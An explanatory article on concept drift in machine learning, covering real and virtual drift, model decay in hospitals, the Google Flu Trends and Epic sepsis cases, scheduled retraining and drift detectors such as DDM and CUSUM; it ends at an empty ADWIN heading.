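# Concept drift: how learned rules go out of date and how the change is detected

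## What it means for a learned rule to go out of date

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates a predictive model's data. When the world changes, part of what the model learned from past cases stops holding, and its predictions get worse even though nobody has altered the model. The term comes from machine learning, particularly the study of data streams, where cases arrive one after another and a system has to respond to each as it arrives. The problem affects spam filters, fraud detectors, sales forecasts and industrial sensors. Researchers who compare one fixed training set with one later test set study much the same problem under the name "dataset shift".

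Suppose a classifier (a program that assigns each input to a category) sorts incoming news articles into relevant and irrelevant for one reader. For months it misclassifies 5% of articles, then the error rate rises to 20% and stays there. The reader's interests may have changed, so that the classifier no longer matches them. But the rise could also come from a change in the supply of articles while the reader's interests stay the same or, over a short period, from chance.

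### Early work

Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, illustrated concept drift with two examples. A fox must revise its idea of prey when summer turns a rabbit's coat brown, and signs of rain stop predicting rain after a volcanic eruption. Their program, STAGGER, counted how often each feature of an object occurred with membership in a category, used those counts to weight the features, and combined features when single ones were not enough. In one test the category first meant "small and red", then "green or circular", then "medium or large". Accuracy fell right after each switch and recovered as new combinations replaced old ones. Schlimmer and Granger also described the central difficulty, which is that when a prediction fails, the learner has to decide whether the failure is noise or the start of a drift.

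A decade later, Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, attributed such changes to hidden contexts, circumstances that the learner cannot observe but that often affect the right answer. Their FLORA programs learned only from a window of recent examples and shrank the window when accuracy dropped. Later versions also stored old descriptions in case an old context returned. The definition of a concept that follows comes from *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), which brought together a scattered literature.

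### Rules, concepts and validity

A rule here means any learned mapping from inputs to predictions or actions. Examples include a whole classifier, one branch of a decision tree, a stored fact and a stored procedure. The concept at time t is the joint distribution Pₜ(X, Y) of the input X and the correct answer Y. It determines how often each input occurs and how often each answer is correct for that input. Concept drift has occurred between times t and u if Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X, Y).

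A concept is defined as a probability distribution because two identical inputs can have different correct answers. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that the older definition, a function from inputs to categories, does not allow for this. Such pairs are common in real data. For example, a reader may like one article and skip another with the same recorded features.

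Suppose that this kind of whim accounts for the whole 5%, so that the reader departs from habit one time in twenty on any given sort of article. The classifier is then valid, in the sense that no other set of answers to the same inputs would produce appreciably fewer errors. A rule is stale if it was valid for the concept it was learned from but is not valid for the present one. Both conditions matter, because most cases mistaken for staleness meet only one of them.

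Authors disagree about what "drift" should cover. *When to Retrain* (2026) reserves the word for changes in the relation between inputs and answers. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) restricts it to changes that nobody could foresee, so hot summers and cool winters are part of one concept. Webb and colleagues instead treat the seasons as a standard example of cyclical drift. Much of the disagreement about seasons depends on what the rule receives as input. One rule can hold all year if the date is among its inputs, but otherwise it goes wrong every autumn.

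### Real and virtual drift

The joint distribution can be written as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), where P(X) describes how often each input occurs and P(Y | X) describes the correct answer for a given input. Real drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input now has a different correct answer. Virtual drift is a change in P(X) alone, so the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its correct answer. Gama and colleagues give the example of someone who reads property news while looking for a flat. If a crisis brings more articles about houses and fewer about holiday homes, the drift is virtual because the reader's interests stay the same. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the drift is real because articles about houses become irrelevant and articles about holiday homes become relevant, even if the mix of articles hasn't changed.

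Either kind of change can raise the classifier's error rate from 5% to 20%. Real drift does this if articles on these two subjects make up one sixth of the stream and the reader's preferences among them reverse, which raises the error rate on those articles from 5% to 95%. Virtual drift does it if the reader is predictable about short notices (2% error) and erratic about long features (32% error, which no rule could reduce), and the share of features rises from 10% to 60%.

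| Kind of drift | Articles | Share before | Error before | Share after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Houses and holiday homes | 1/6 | 5% | 1/6 | 95% |
| Real | All others | 5/6 | 5% | 5/6 | 5% |
| Real | Whole stream | | 5% | | 20% |
| Virtual | Long features | 10% | 32% | 60% | 32% |
| Virtual | Short notices | 90% | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Virtual | Whole stream | | 5% | | 20% |

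Only the real drift has made the rule out of date. Reversing the rule's answers on one sixth of the articles would bring its error back to 5%, whereas no change to the rule would reduce the error in the virtual case.

Different papers use different names for the same kinds of drift. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) lists "data drift", "dataset shift" and "type I concept drift" as names for a change in the inputs, "type II" for a change in the answers, and "type III" for both at once. The meaning of "virtual drift" has also changed. Widmer and Kubat (1993) used it in *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* for drift that took place in the computer model rather than in the world, for instance because the training examples arrived in a skewed order.

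Whether a drift counts as real or virtual depends on which inputs are recorded. Widmer and Kubat describe a system that learned to tell when a computer in a cluster was overloaded and should pass on work. The correct answer depended on the kind of workload, but the system had access only to the lengths of various queues. Each time the workload changed, the same queue lengths called for a different answer, which is real drift. If the workload had been one of the inputs, the same change would have counted as virtual drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and Sabourin, 2026) therefore classifies drifts by the part of the causal process that changed, such as an outside variable, a mechanism or a confounder (a common cause of input and answer). This classification is more useful to someone repairing a model, but it requires a causal model, which the data stream alone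 doesn't provide.

### The shape and size of a change

Let P₀ be the old concept and P₁ the new one. In abrupt drift, the stream switches from P₀ to P₁ at once, as when a plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. In gradual drift, the two concepts alternate while the new one becomes steadily more common. For example, the reader who has bought a house still sometimes returns to the old interest. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) models gradual drift as a mixture, Pₜ = (1 − s)P₀ + sP₁, where s climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Over the nominal width of the transition, s rises from about 12% to about 88%. A fixed rule's error rate changes linearly with s, so the classifier's error rate rises from 6.8% to 18.2%.

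At the halfway point of the mixture in the running example, the classifier errs on 12.5% of articles. Any replacement rule would have the same error rate, because each answer is now correct half the time on the contested sixth of articles. The old rule remains the best available until then, so its error rate rises before it goes out of date.

In incremental drift, the concept changes through a series of intermediate concepts. For example, the reader may want news of homes above a certain price, and that price rises slightly each month. There is one correct threshold at any moment, but a fixed rule misclassifies news of homes priced between the old threshold and the current one, and this range keeps widening. A sensor that slowly wears out behaves the same way. In recurring drift, a concept returns after an absence, so an old rule becomes valid again. *When to Retrain* simulates this by switching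 between two concepts every 1,000 steps.

Researchers use these labels inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) observed that "gradual" was being used for two different types of change. Webb and colleagues instead define three terms that can all apply to the same drift: "probabilistic" for a mixture of the old and new concepts, "incremental" for any steady progress from the old concept towards the new, and "gradual" for any drift that stays within a set limit over each short period.

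They also proposed to measure drift as well as name it. Given some distance D between distributions:

- Magnitude is D(t, u), the distance between the concepts at the start and the end of the drift.
- Duration is u − t.
- Path length is the total distance covered along the way, which exceeds the magnitude if the concept wanders or doubles back.
- Rate is the speed of change at a given moment, and the average rate is path length divided by duration.

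Webb and colleagues don't specify which distance D to use. Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, makes the arithmetic easy. By this measure, the reversal of the reader's tastes has a magnitude of 0.15. If the reversal is spread evenly over 1,000 articles, its average rate is 0.00015 per article. If the reader reverses, changes back and reverses again, the magnitude is still 0.15, but the path length is 0.45.

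On this scale, the error rate of a fixed rule can't change by more than the magnitude of the drift, because "the rule errs" is an event with a probability under each concept. A jump from 5% to 20% therefore proves a drift of at least 0.15. However, a large drift can leave the error rate unchanged. The virtual drift in the table has a magnitude of 0.5, more than three times that of the real one, and it left the rule as good as it was. *Learning under Concept Drift* notes that speed and severity depend on the length of stream under examination. A transition that takes 1,000 articles is slow in a stream of 2,000 but sudden in a stream of a million.

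### Labels, delay and test-then-train evaluation

All the error rates so far assume that somebody eventually learns the correct answer for each case, called its label. Gama and colleagues describe an adaptive system as working in a loop, in which it predicts the answer for a new input, diagnoses the loss once the label arrives, and updates the model if needed.

Test-then-train evaluation, also known as prequential evaluation, uses this loop to measure the model's error. The system tests the model on each new case before letting the model learn from it, so every case serves as a fair test and then as training material. The 1993 version of FLORA already worked this way and tracked its accuracy over the latest twenty examples. How to interpret the resulting record depends on whether the model keeps learning. *When to Retrain* distinguishes a model that learns from every labelled case from one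 that stays frozen until somebody retrains it. A frozen model's error stays high after a real drift, but a model that updates itself may bring its error back down before anybody notices the change, so its record reflects both the drift and the model's adaptation to it. The classifier in the running example is frozen.

Labels also come late. A reader may click at once, but a lender waits months to learn whether a borrower defaults. If the labels of the news classifier lag by 500 articles, the classifier makes about 75 extra errors on the first 500 articles after the change before any of those errors can count as evidence. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, note that a long delay makes it impractical to monitor performance, which leaves indirect signs such as the distribution of the inputs. These signs cannot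 show a change in P(Y | X) if the distribution of the inputs stays the same.

### What looks like a stale rule and is not

A rule that performs badly now may never have been valid. Usually this is because the model overfitted, meaning that it learned accidents of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. A classifier might err on 5% of the articles it learned from and on 20% of fresh ones from the first day, so comparing the 5% in the training report with today's 20% would wrongly suggest that the world had changed. The test-then-train record can distinguish the two cases if it goes back to the beginning, because a rule that has gone out of date must once have done well on fresh cases. An overfitted model needs a simpler form or more data, which can be old, but after a real drift, training on old data from the affected region would give the model wrong answers.

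A valid rule may also make many errors in a short stretch by chance. If its true error rate is 5%, the chance of four or more errors (20% or worse) in a given block of twenty articles is about 1.6%. In 1,000 articles, which contain fifty such blocks, the chance that at least one block is that bad is about 55%. The chance of an error rate of 20% or worse in a single block of a hundred articles is roughly one in ten million. Bad luck averages out over more cases and drift does not, so it takes more cases to tell them apart. Until those cases arrive, the learner is guessing, as Widmer and Kubat acknowledged of their own program.

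A valid rule that meets a new mix of inputs is harder to recognise, because the overall error rate does rise and stays higher. But the error rate for each type of article is unchanged, at 2% on notices and 32% on features. According to *What Changed?* (2026), the common detectors that monitor a model's errors raise alarms on such streams, and retraining in response wastes labels and can damage the model's calibration (the match between its stated probabilities and how often it is right).

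That advice fits the news classifier because the 32% is a floor, but it may not fit other cases of virtual drift. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe a weather model that was trained on autumn data and then receives winter data. The laws of weather haven't changed, but the model may do badly on conditions that were rare in its training data, and a better rule for those conditions exists. The virtual drift has exposed a region where the model's rule was never valid. Adding winter data would help, and the autumn data remain correct. *What Changed?* names collecting new data as one proper response to virtual drift.

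### Hard cases

Some changes are over before anyone can learn from them. Webb and colleagues call this a blip and give the example of Cyber Monday, the one-day online sale after Thanksgiving, when a shop's figures are unlike any other day's. A blip differs from an outlier, which is a single odd case. The concept has changed by the formal definition, and the rule is out of date for the day. Replacing it would still be a mistake, because the new rule would be ready at about the time the old concept returned, and a system that cannot restore its old model would then have to retrain a second time.

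No learner can track a concept whose correct answer flips at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example. Widmer and Kubat also report a limit found by Helmbold and Long for simple rules whose boundary between categories is a flat surface or a box. No algorithm can keep its error below ε if successive concepts disagree on more than a constant times ε²/n of cases, where n is the number of input dimensions. Halving the permitted error cuts the tolerable drift to a quarter. It seems best to use "stale" only to describe the rule and to decide separately whether to replace it, based on how long the new concept will last.

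A rule can also fail in only one region. Webb and colleagues observe that when criminals invent a new kind of fraud, the right answers change only for the cases that resemble it. The reader's change of taste was of this kind and affected one sixth of the stream. The classifier as a whole became stale, since better answers were available, but five sixths of its answers were as good as ever. If the classifier is a decision tree, only certain branches are stale, and discarding the whole tree would also discard the valid ones. Changes in small regions are also easy to miss, because even a complete reversal on 1% of the stream raises the overall error only from 5% to 5.9%.

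The most awkward case is a change in P(Y | X) that leaves the error rate unchanged. Such a change is sometimes harmless. If the reader becomes a little more predictable about half of the articles (3% error) and a little less about the other half (7%), P(Y | X) has changed for every input, but the best answers are the same and the error is still 5%. Real drift can also lower the error. In an example from Webb and colleagues, two products are equally common and each has a 10% defect rate, until an improvement halves the rate for one of them. Always predicting "no defect" is the best rule both before and after the improvement, and its error falls from 10% to 7.5%. Gama and colleagues conclude that only changes that affect the decision require adaptation.

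The decision can change, though, without changing the error rate. Suppose the reader becomes perfectly consistent and at the same time reverses preference on 5% of the articles. The classifier is now wrong about all of that 5% and right about everything else, so its error rate is still 5%. No rule could have done better before the change, but a rule with no errors is now possible, and the classifier has become stale in the full sense of the definition. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) studies what it calls model drift, a deterioration in the model's performance, and by that criterion no drift has occurred here. The criterion is practical, but it compares the model with its own past. The loss in this case shows only when the classifier is compared with a model trained on recent labels, or when its errors are broken down by type of article.

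## How quickly models in use lose accuracy

Researchers measure how models in use lose accuracy by freezing a model at one date and scoring it on data from later dates. The losses range from almost nothing over ten years to most of a model's predictive power within one year, and a large loss doesn't always mean that the world has changed.

### An ageing experiment on 32 datasets

The broadest test comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets, of which 15 recorded flight delays at US airports, 11 share prices, four patient delays at hospital clinics and two the weather in Basel. To each they applied four common kinds of model: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They then simulated thousands of deployments. Each simulation picked a random start date t₀, trained the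 model on the year before it, and tested the model again after a random interval dT, the model's age. The measure of decay was the ratio of the later mean squared error to the initial one:

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Vela and colleagues reported degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. In some pairs the error grew slowly, and in others it stayed low for a year or more and then rose sharply. In others still, the typical error barely changed but the gap between good and bad cases widened, which an average would have hidden. Some errors rose and fell over 365 days, even for clinic and airport data that had no visible seasonal pattern.

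The 91% figure should be read with caution, because the paper sets no threshold for counting a pair as degraded. It also isn't a rate for models in general, since 26 of the 32 datasets concern airports or shares. Error ratios can also mislead, because the same ratio can mean a small loss of accuracy for one model and a large loss for another. All the models started with an R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for) between 0.7 and 0.9. If the squared error doubles while the variation stays the same, an R² of 0.9 falls to 0.8, which may be tolerable, but an R² of 0.7 falls to 0.4.

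Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is separate from drift. Their best evidence is that two models trained on the same data can age quite differently. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while the linear regression stayed accurate. But a fixed model's expected error depends only on the model and the concept, so it would not have risen systematically with age if the concept had stayed the same. The experiment does show that models differ in how much accuracy they lose under a given drift. A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price above the highest in that data, whereas a linear regression can. The experiment excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome but did not separate real from virtual drift in the rest.

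### Losses measured in hospitals

Most of the recent field measurements come from medicine and are usually given as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on data from 2018. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) followed a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital in Western Australia will admit. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) followed models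 at a Boston hospital that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025) tested a model of drug-resistant infections on data from the year after its training period.

| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC when fresh | AUROC when aged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, death in intensive care | 2017 (fresh), 2008 (aged) | 2018 | 0.878 | 0.852 |
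| Williams and colleagues, admission | 2016–17 | 2018–23 | 0.860 | 0.875 (mean) |
| Yang and colleagues, sepsis, neural network on vital signs and age | 2008–10 | 2017–19 | 0.723 | 0.707 |
| Yang and colleagues, sepsis, logistic regression on full records | 2008–10 | 2017–19 | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Yang and colleagues, sepsis, neural network on full records | 2008–10 | 2017–19 | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| Drug-resistant infections | 2020–23 | 2024 | 0.924 | 0.586 |

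The evidence is weakest for the largest loss in the table. The 2024 test of the infection model had only 60 cases, so the 95% interval is 0.47 to 0.70. The share of fully resistant infections had also fallen from 76% to 38%.

The collapse of the neural network in Boston has a clearer cause. In October 2015 the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Diabetes, for example, now had a code that was not in the model's training data. Without any diagnosis codes among its inputs, the network still scored 0.671 in 2017–19. Yang and colleagues conclude that the switch was a major cause of decay, and for the network that seems right. The logistic regression probably declined for another reason, because it lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. One possible reason is a change in how the hospital recorded the sepsis cases that the model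 was meant to predict. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order microbiology samples. Doctors took fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12.

The usual way of testing a model would not have shown this loss of accuracy. When Yang and colleagues mixed patients from every year and split them at random into training and test sets, the network scored 0.787.

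The Australian model's bed forecasts became less accurate, but its AUROC showed no apparent decay, so a hospital monitoring only the AUROC would have had no reason to intervene. The AUROC measures only ranking, whereas the hospital wanted to know how many beds to prepare, which requires predicted probabilities that add up correctly. The average daily error was about 0.04 beds on the 2016–17 data and 7.4 beds over the following six years. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19.

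A modest decline in ranking can also affect patient care. According to *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022), if a sepsis model from 2008–10 were applied to 100 intensive-care patients in 2017–19, 11 of whom had sepsis, it would miss one more of those 11 than it did when new and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89.

The natural rate at which fraud and credit models lose accuracy is harder to measure because the true outcomes are known only later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, used about 590,000 transactions but introduced the drift artificially, so the experiment tests monitoring methods and does not measure a natural rate of decay.

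### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates were available sooner than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which arrived one to two weeks late. *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how Google tested 50 million common queries and kept the 45 that best tracked the CDC's past figures. For the 2007–08 season, which was not used to fit the model, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

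In spring 2009 Google Flu Trends badly underestimated the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic, and Google revised the model. From August 2011 the revised version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and early in 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, gave two explanations, the first of which is overfitting. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match by accident, and many things besides flu peak in winter. The developers had already needed to remove searches about high-school basketball. A rule that partly detects winter will do well on any ordinary flu season, so the test on 2007–08 was much weaker than a correlation of 0.97 suggests. The model failed its first real test of whether it was tracking flu, a pandemic that began in spring, so the part of the rule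 that detected winter had probably never been sound.

The second explanation is that the world changed, partly because of Google itself. In 2011 its search engine began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could produce more flu-related searches for the same amount of illness. That is real drift, because the same volume of searches now called for a lower estimate. Press coverage of a severe season may have had a similar effect. This explains the persistent overestimates after 2011 better than overfitting alone does, but Google never published the list of queries, so nobody outside the company could work out how much of the error came from each cause.

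Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from two-week-old CDC flu figures was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. So the search data did contain information about flu, and regular recalibration against the CDC figures would have removed much of the error.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, sells a model that warns staff of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built the first version on patient data from 2013 to 2015. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. The episode is now a standard example of drift.

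*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed healthier patients and would raise the proportion with alerts even if the model scored each patient as before. But cancellations cannot add alerts, so even if none of the absent patients would have triggered one, at least 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than usual or had the new disease.

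It is unclear whether those alerts were wrong. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) treats their frequency as a sign of worse performance, on the grounds that fever is related to sepsis differently in patients with COVID-19. If so, and if the model's inputs could not identify those patients, this was real drift. But Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that correct alerts can also overwhelm a ward. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. There is strong evidence that the inputs changed, but it is only plausible that the right answers for given inputs changed too.

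Epic's sepsis model already had problems before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The article also reported that, at the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false.

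Decay could explain some of that gap, since the training data were at least three years old, but a more likely cause is that the two sides measured different things. One of the Michigan researchers said, in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which give little information about when the illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as inputs, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance on data from before any treatment or test. The rule may have been valid for predicting which patients would get a sepsis code, given what their doctors had already done, but it was probably never sound for early warning.

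Later results don't suggest steady decay either. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the old model silently alongside its successor at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The old model scored 0.65 to 0.84, no lower than at Michigan before the pandemic, though the studies define sepsis differently. The successor, which each site tuned on its own patients, scored 0.82 to 0.92. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

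### Why rates of decay differ

The Boston results suggest that how quickly a model loses accuracy depends as much on its inputs as on its subject. Blood pressure and heart rate are linked to sepsis by physiology, which hardly changes in a decade. The link between illness and diagnosis codes, sampling habits or search queries depends on what institutions and people do, which can change overnight. A model that relies on such inputs may be more accurate at first, but it will usually need replacing sooner.

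Fraud and malware are harder because the people behind them want the model to fail. A successful detector gives them a reason to change tactics, which shortens the time it stays accurate. Solozobov notes that, as fraudsters change tactics, they try to keep their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones.

Predictions can also change the behaviour of people with no hostile intent. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the standard research definition of sepsis counts those orders as evidence of infection. The alert then helps create the label that confirms it, and Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their figures. Somewhat reassuringly, they found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model arrived. Conversely, if early treatment prevents sepsis, a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm,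 and a model retrained on that record would learn that the warning signs were harmless.

### Retraining on a schedule

Many organisations simply retrain at fixed intervals, and experimenters use the same idea as a baseline for judging drift detectors. A rough calculation shows what such a schedule assumes. Suppose that the news classifier's concept changes with probability h at each article (the hazard rate), that each change adds d = 0.15 to the error rate until the next retraining, and that retraining restores the old error rate at a cost equivalent to C errors. If the classifier is retrained every N articles and changes are rare, a change goes uncorrected for N/2 articles on average. The cost per article is then about

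C/N + h·d·N/2,

which is lowest at N = √(2C/(h·d)). With C = 30 and one change in 10,000 articles, the best interval is 2,000 articles. The costs of retraining and the labels are known in advance, or nearly so, but h is a guess about the future.

A rough guess of how often changes come is good enough. If they come four times as often as expected, the best interval is 1,000 articles, and keeping to 2,000 costs only 25% more. But if they come once in a million articles, keeping to 2,000 costs five times as much as using the best interval. The calculation also assumes a constant hazard rate, which doesn't appear to hold in the Boston or Michigan records.

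Williams and colleagues compared retraining every quarter with retraining every half-year. The AUROCs were 0.892 and 0.893 respectively, and daily errors were between 4 and 4.5 beds under both schedules, so the extra work of quarterly retraining had no detectable benefit. Under both schedules, the bed error still rose over the six years. Williams and colleagues suggest that this happened because each retraining used all the earlier data, so recent changes made up only a small part of what the model learned. But training only on recent data can also increase error. In the ageing experiment, a neural network trained on three months of weather had higher seasonal peaks in its error than one trained on a full year.

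Retraining also needs recent labels, which may not exist yet and, as *Time to Retrain?* points out, are expensive to produce by hand. Solozobov notes that in finance, late labels and the checks that regulated firms make before releasing a model can together delay confirmation of a problem until six months or more after its first signs. A monthly schedule would then train each new model on evidence that was already half a year old. Vela and colleagues add that hospitals have tended to avoid automatic retraining because a new model can introduce new errors.

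Some changes have a known date. The Boston hospital could have prepared for its new diagnosis codes before October 2015 by translating them into the old ones or removing them from the model. Updates at regular intervals would not have been timed to that month.

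## Telling a real change from a run of errors

A drift detector tests for change instead of following a fixed timetable. After each labelled case, it either raises an alarm or continues to the next case. A rule that is still valid can also produce a run of errors, so any such test sometimes raises a false alarm. Making false alarms rarer means that real changes take longer to detect.

### Delay against false alarms

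The simplest detector for the news classifier cuts the stream into blocks of twenty articles and raises an alarm when a block contains too many errors. The binomial distribution gives the consequences of each limit, if the change from 5% to 20% comes at the start of a block:

| Errors in a block that raise the alarm | Average cases between false alarms | Average delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
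| 4 or more | 1,260 | 34 |
| 5 or more | 7,800 | 54 |
| 6 or more | 61,000 | 102 |

Raising the limit by one error makes false alarms six to eight times rarer but less than doubles the delay. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm false alarms and delays do. Suppose, as in the calculation for scheduled retraining, that one retraining counts as 30 errors and that one change comes in 10,000 articles. With a limit of four, false alarms then add the equivalent of about 240 errors per change, and the delay adds five. With a limit of six, false alarms add five and the delay adds fifteen. Including the one retraining that is needed, the total for a limit of six is about 50, against 300 for the best fixed schedule. This comparison favors the detector, because it assumes that labels arrive at once and that the hundred or so articles since the change are enough to retrain on.

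The average run length is the average number of cases before a false alarm when nothing changes. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak formally stated the task as finding the alarm rule with the smallest expected delay among those whose average run length is at least some chosen number B. A rule's delay is therefore hard to interpret without its average run length.

### DDM and EDDM

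The Drift Detection Method (DDM) borrows from the control charts that factories use to monitor production. After i cases it computes the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation, σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i). It stores the values of both from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and σ_min. It then applies two limits:

- Warning: pᵢ + σᵢ ≥ p_min + 2σ_min
- Alarm: pᵢ + σᵢ ≥ p_min + 3σ_min

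A system typically starts storing new cases at the warning and retrains on them at the alarm.

Suppose that the news classifier has made 50 errors in 1,000 articles and that the current value of pᵢ + σᵢ is the lowest so far. Then p_min = 0.05 and σ_min = 0.0069, so the alarm limit is 0.0707. After n articles at the new error rate of 20%, the expected value of pᵢ is (50 + 0.2n)/(1,000 + n). The sum pᵢ + σᵢ passes the warning limit at n = 47 and the alarm limit at n = 98, when the error rate over the whole record is only 6.3%. That rise of about two standard deviations is enough to trigger the alarm because the sum also includes σᵢ, which adds about one more.

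Gama and colleagues give the alarm limit a confidence level of 99%, but that figure applies to a single test. DDM repeats the test after every case and compares each result with the best result so far, which may be due to luck. False alarms are a particular risk at the start of a stream. The normal approximation behind the limits needs about 30 cases, so suppose DDM raises no alarms before then. With a 5% error rate, there is a 21% chance that the first 30 cases contain no errors. If so, p_min and σ_min are both zero, and the next error raises an alarm.

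The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the distance between successive errors. According to Khan and Sadaoui, it tracks the mean distance p and its standard deviation σ, and divides p + 2σ by the highest value it has reached. It issues a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and an alarm when it falls below 0.90. In the running example, errors come 20 articles apart on average before the change and 5 apart after it. The ratio should pass the warning limit after 8 new errors (about 40 articles) and the alarm limit after 16 (about 80).

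EDDM reacts quickly, but it can raise false alarms. After only 50 errors, the mean distance between them has a standard error of about 14%, so a 10% fall could easily happen by chance. This fits Khan and Sadaoui's description of EDDM as sensitive to noise. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, also warn of frequent alarms early in learning. Khan and Sadaoui prefer EDDM for gradual changes of moderate speed and DDM for sudden ones.

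### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which Page introduced in 1954, adds up the errors in excess of the normal rate. Let eₜ be 1 if the classifier errs on case t and 0 otherwise, let p₀ be the normal error rate, and let δ be a tolerance for changes too small to matter. The sum starts at zero and follows

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − p₀ − δ).

The test raises an alarm when gₜ passes a threshold λ. With p₀ = 0.05 and δ = 0.005, each error adds 0.945 to gₜ and each correct answer subtracts 0.055, but gₜ never falls below zero. Before the change, gₜ tends to fall by 0.005 per case, so it stays near zero. After the change, it rises by 0.145 per case on average. With λ = 50, the expected delay is 50/0.145, or about 345 cases.

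In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) give the general formula for the delay as λ/(Δe − δ), where Δe is the rise in the error rate. They also note that the expected time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold λ. Doubling the threshold therefore doubles the delay but roughly squares the time between false alarms. These figures hold for a frozen classifier, since a model that keeps learning may correct itself before the sum reaches the threshold.

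The Page-Hinkley test is a variant that learns the normal rate from the stream. It replaces p₀ with the average error up to that point, ēₜ, and lets the total run below zero:

m_T = Σ (eₜ − ēₜ − δ), summed over t = 1 to T.

The test raises an alarm when m_T exceeds its lowest past value by more than λ. If the reference stays fixed at 5%, this is the same test as CUSUM and the delay is again 345 cases. With the running average, the delay is about 415 cases, because errors made after the change raise the average that the test compares later errors with.

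The running average is slower, but it protects against a bad estimate of p₀. An estimate from 1,000 cases has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the tolerance of 0.5. Nearly one such estimate in four will be too low by more than the tolerance. A sum with a fixed reference then climbs steadily even though nothing has changed. For example, if the true rate is 6% and the reference is 5%, the sum reaches 50 after about 10,000 cases.

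### ADWIN

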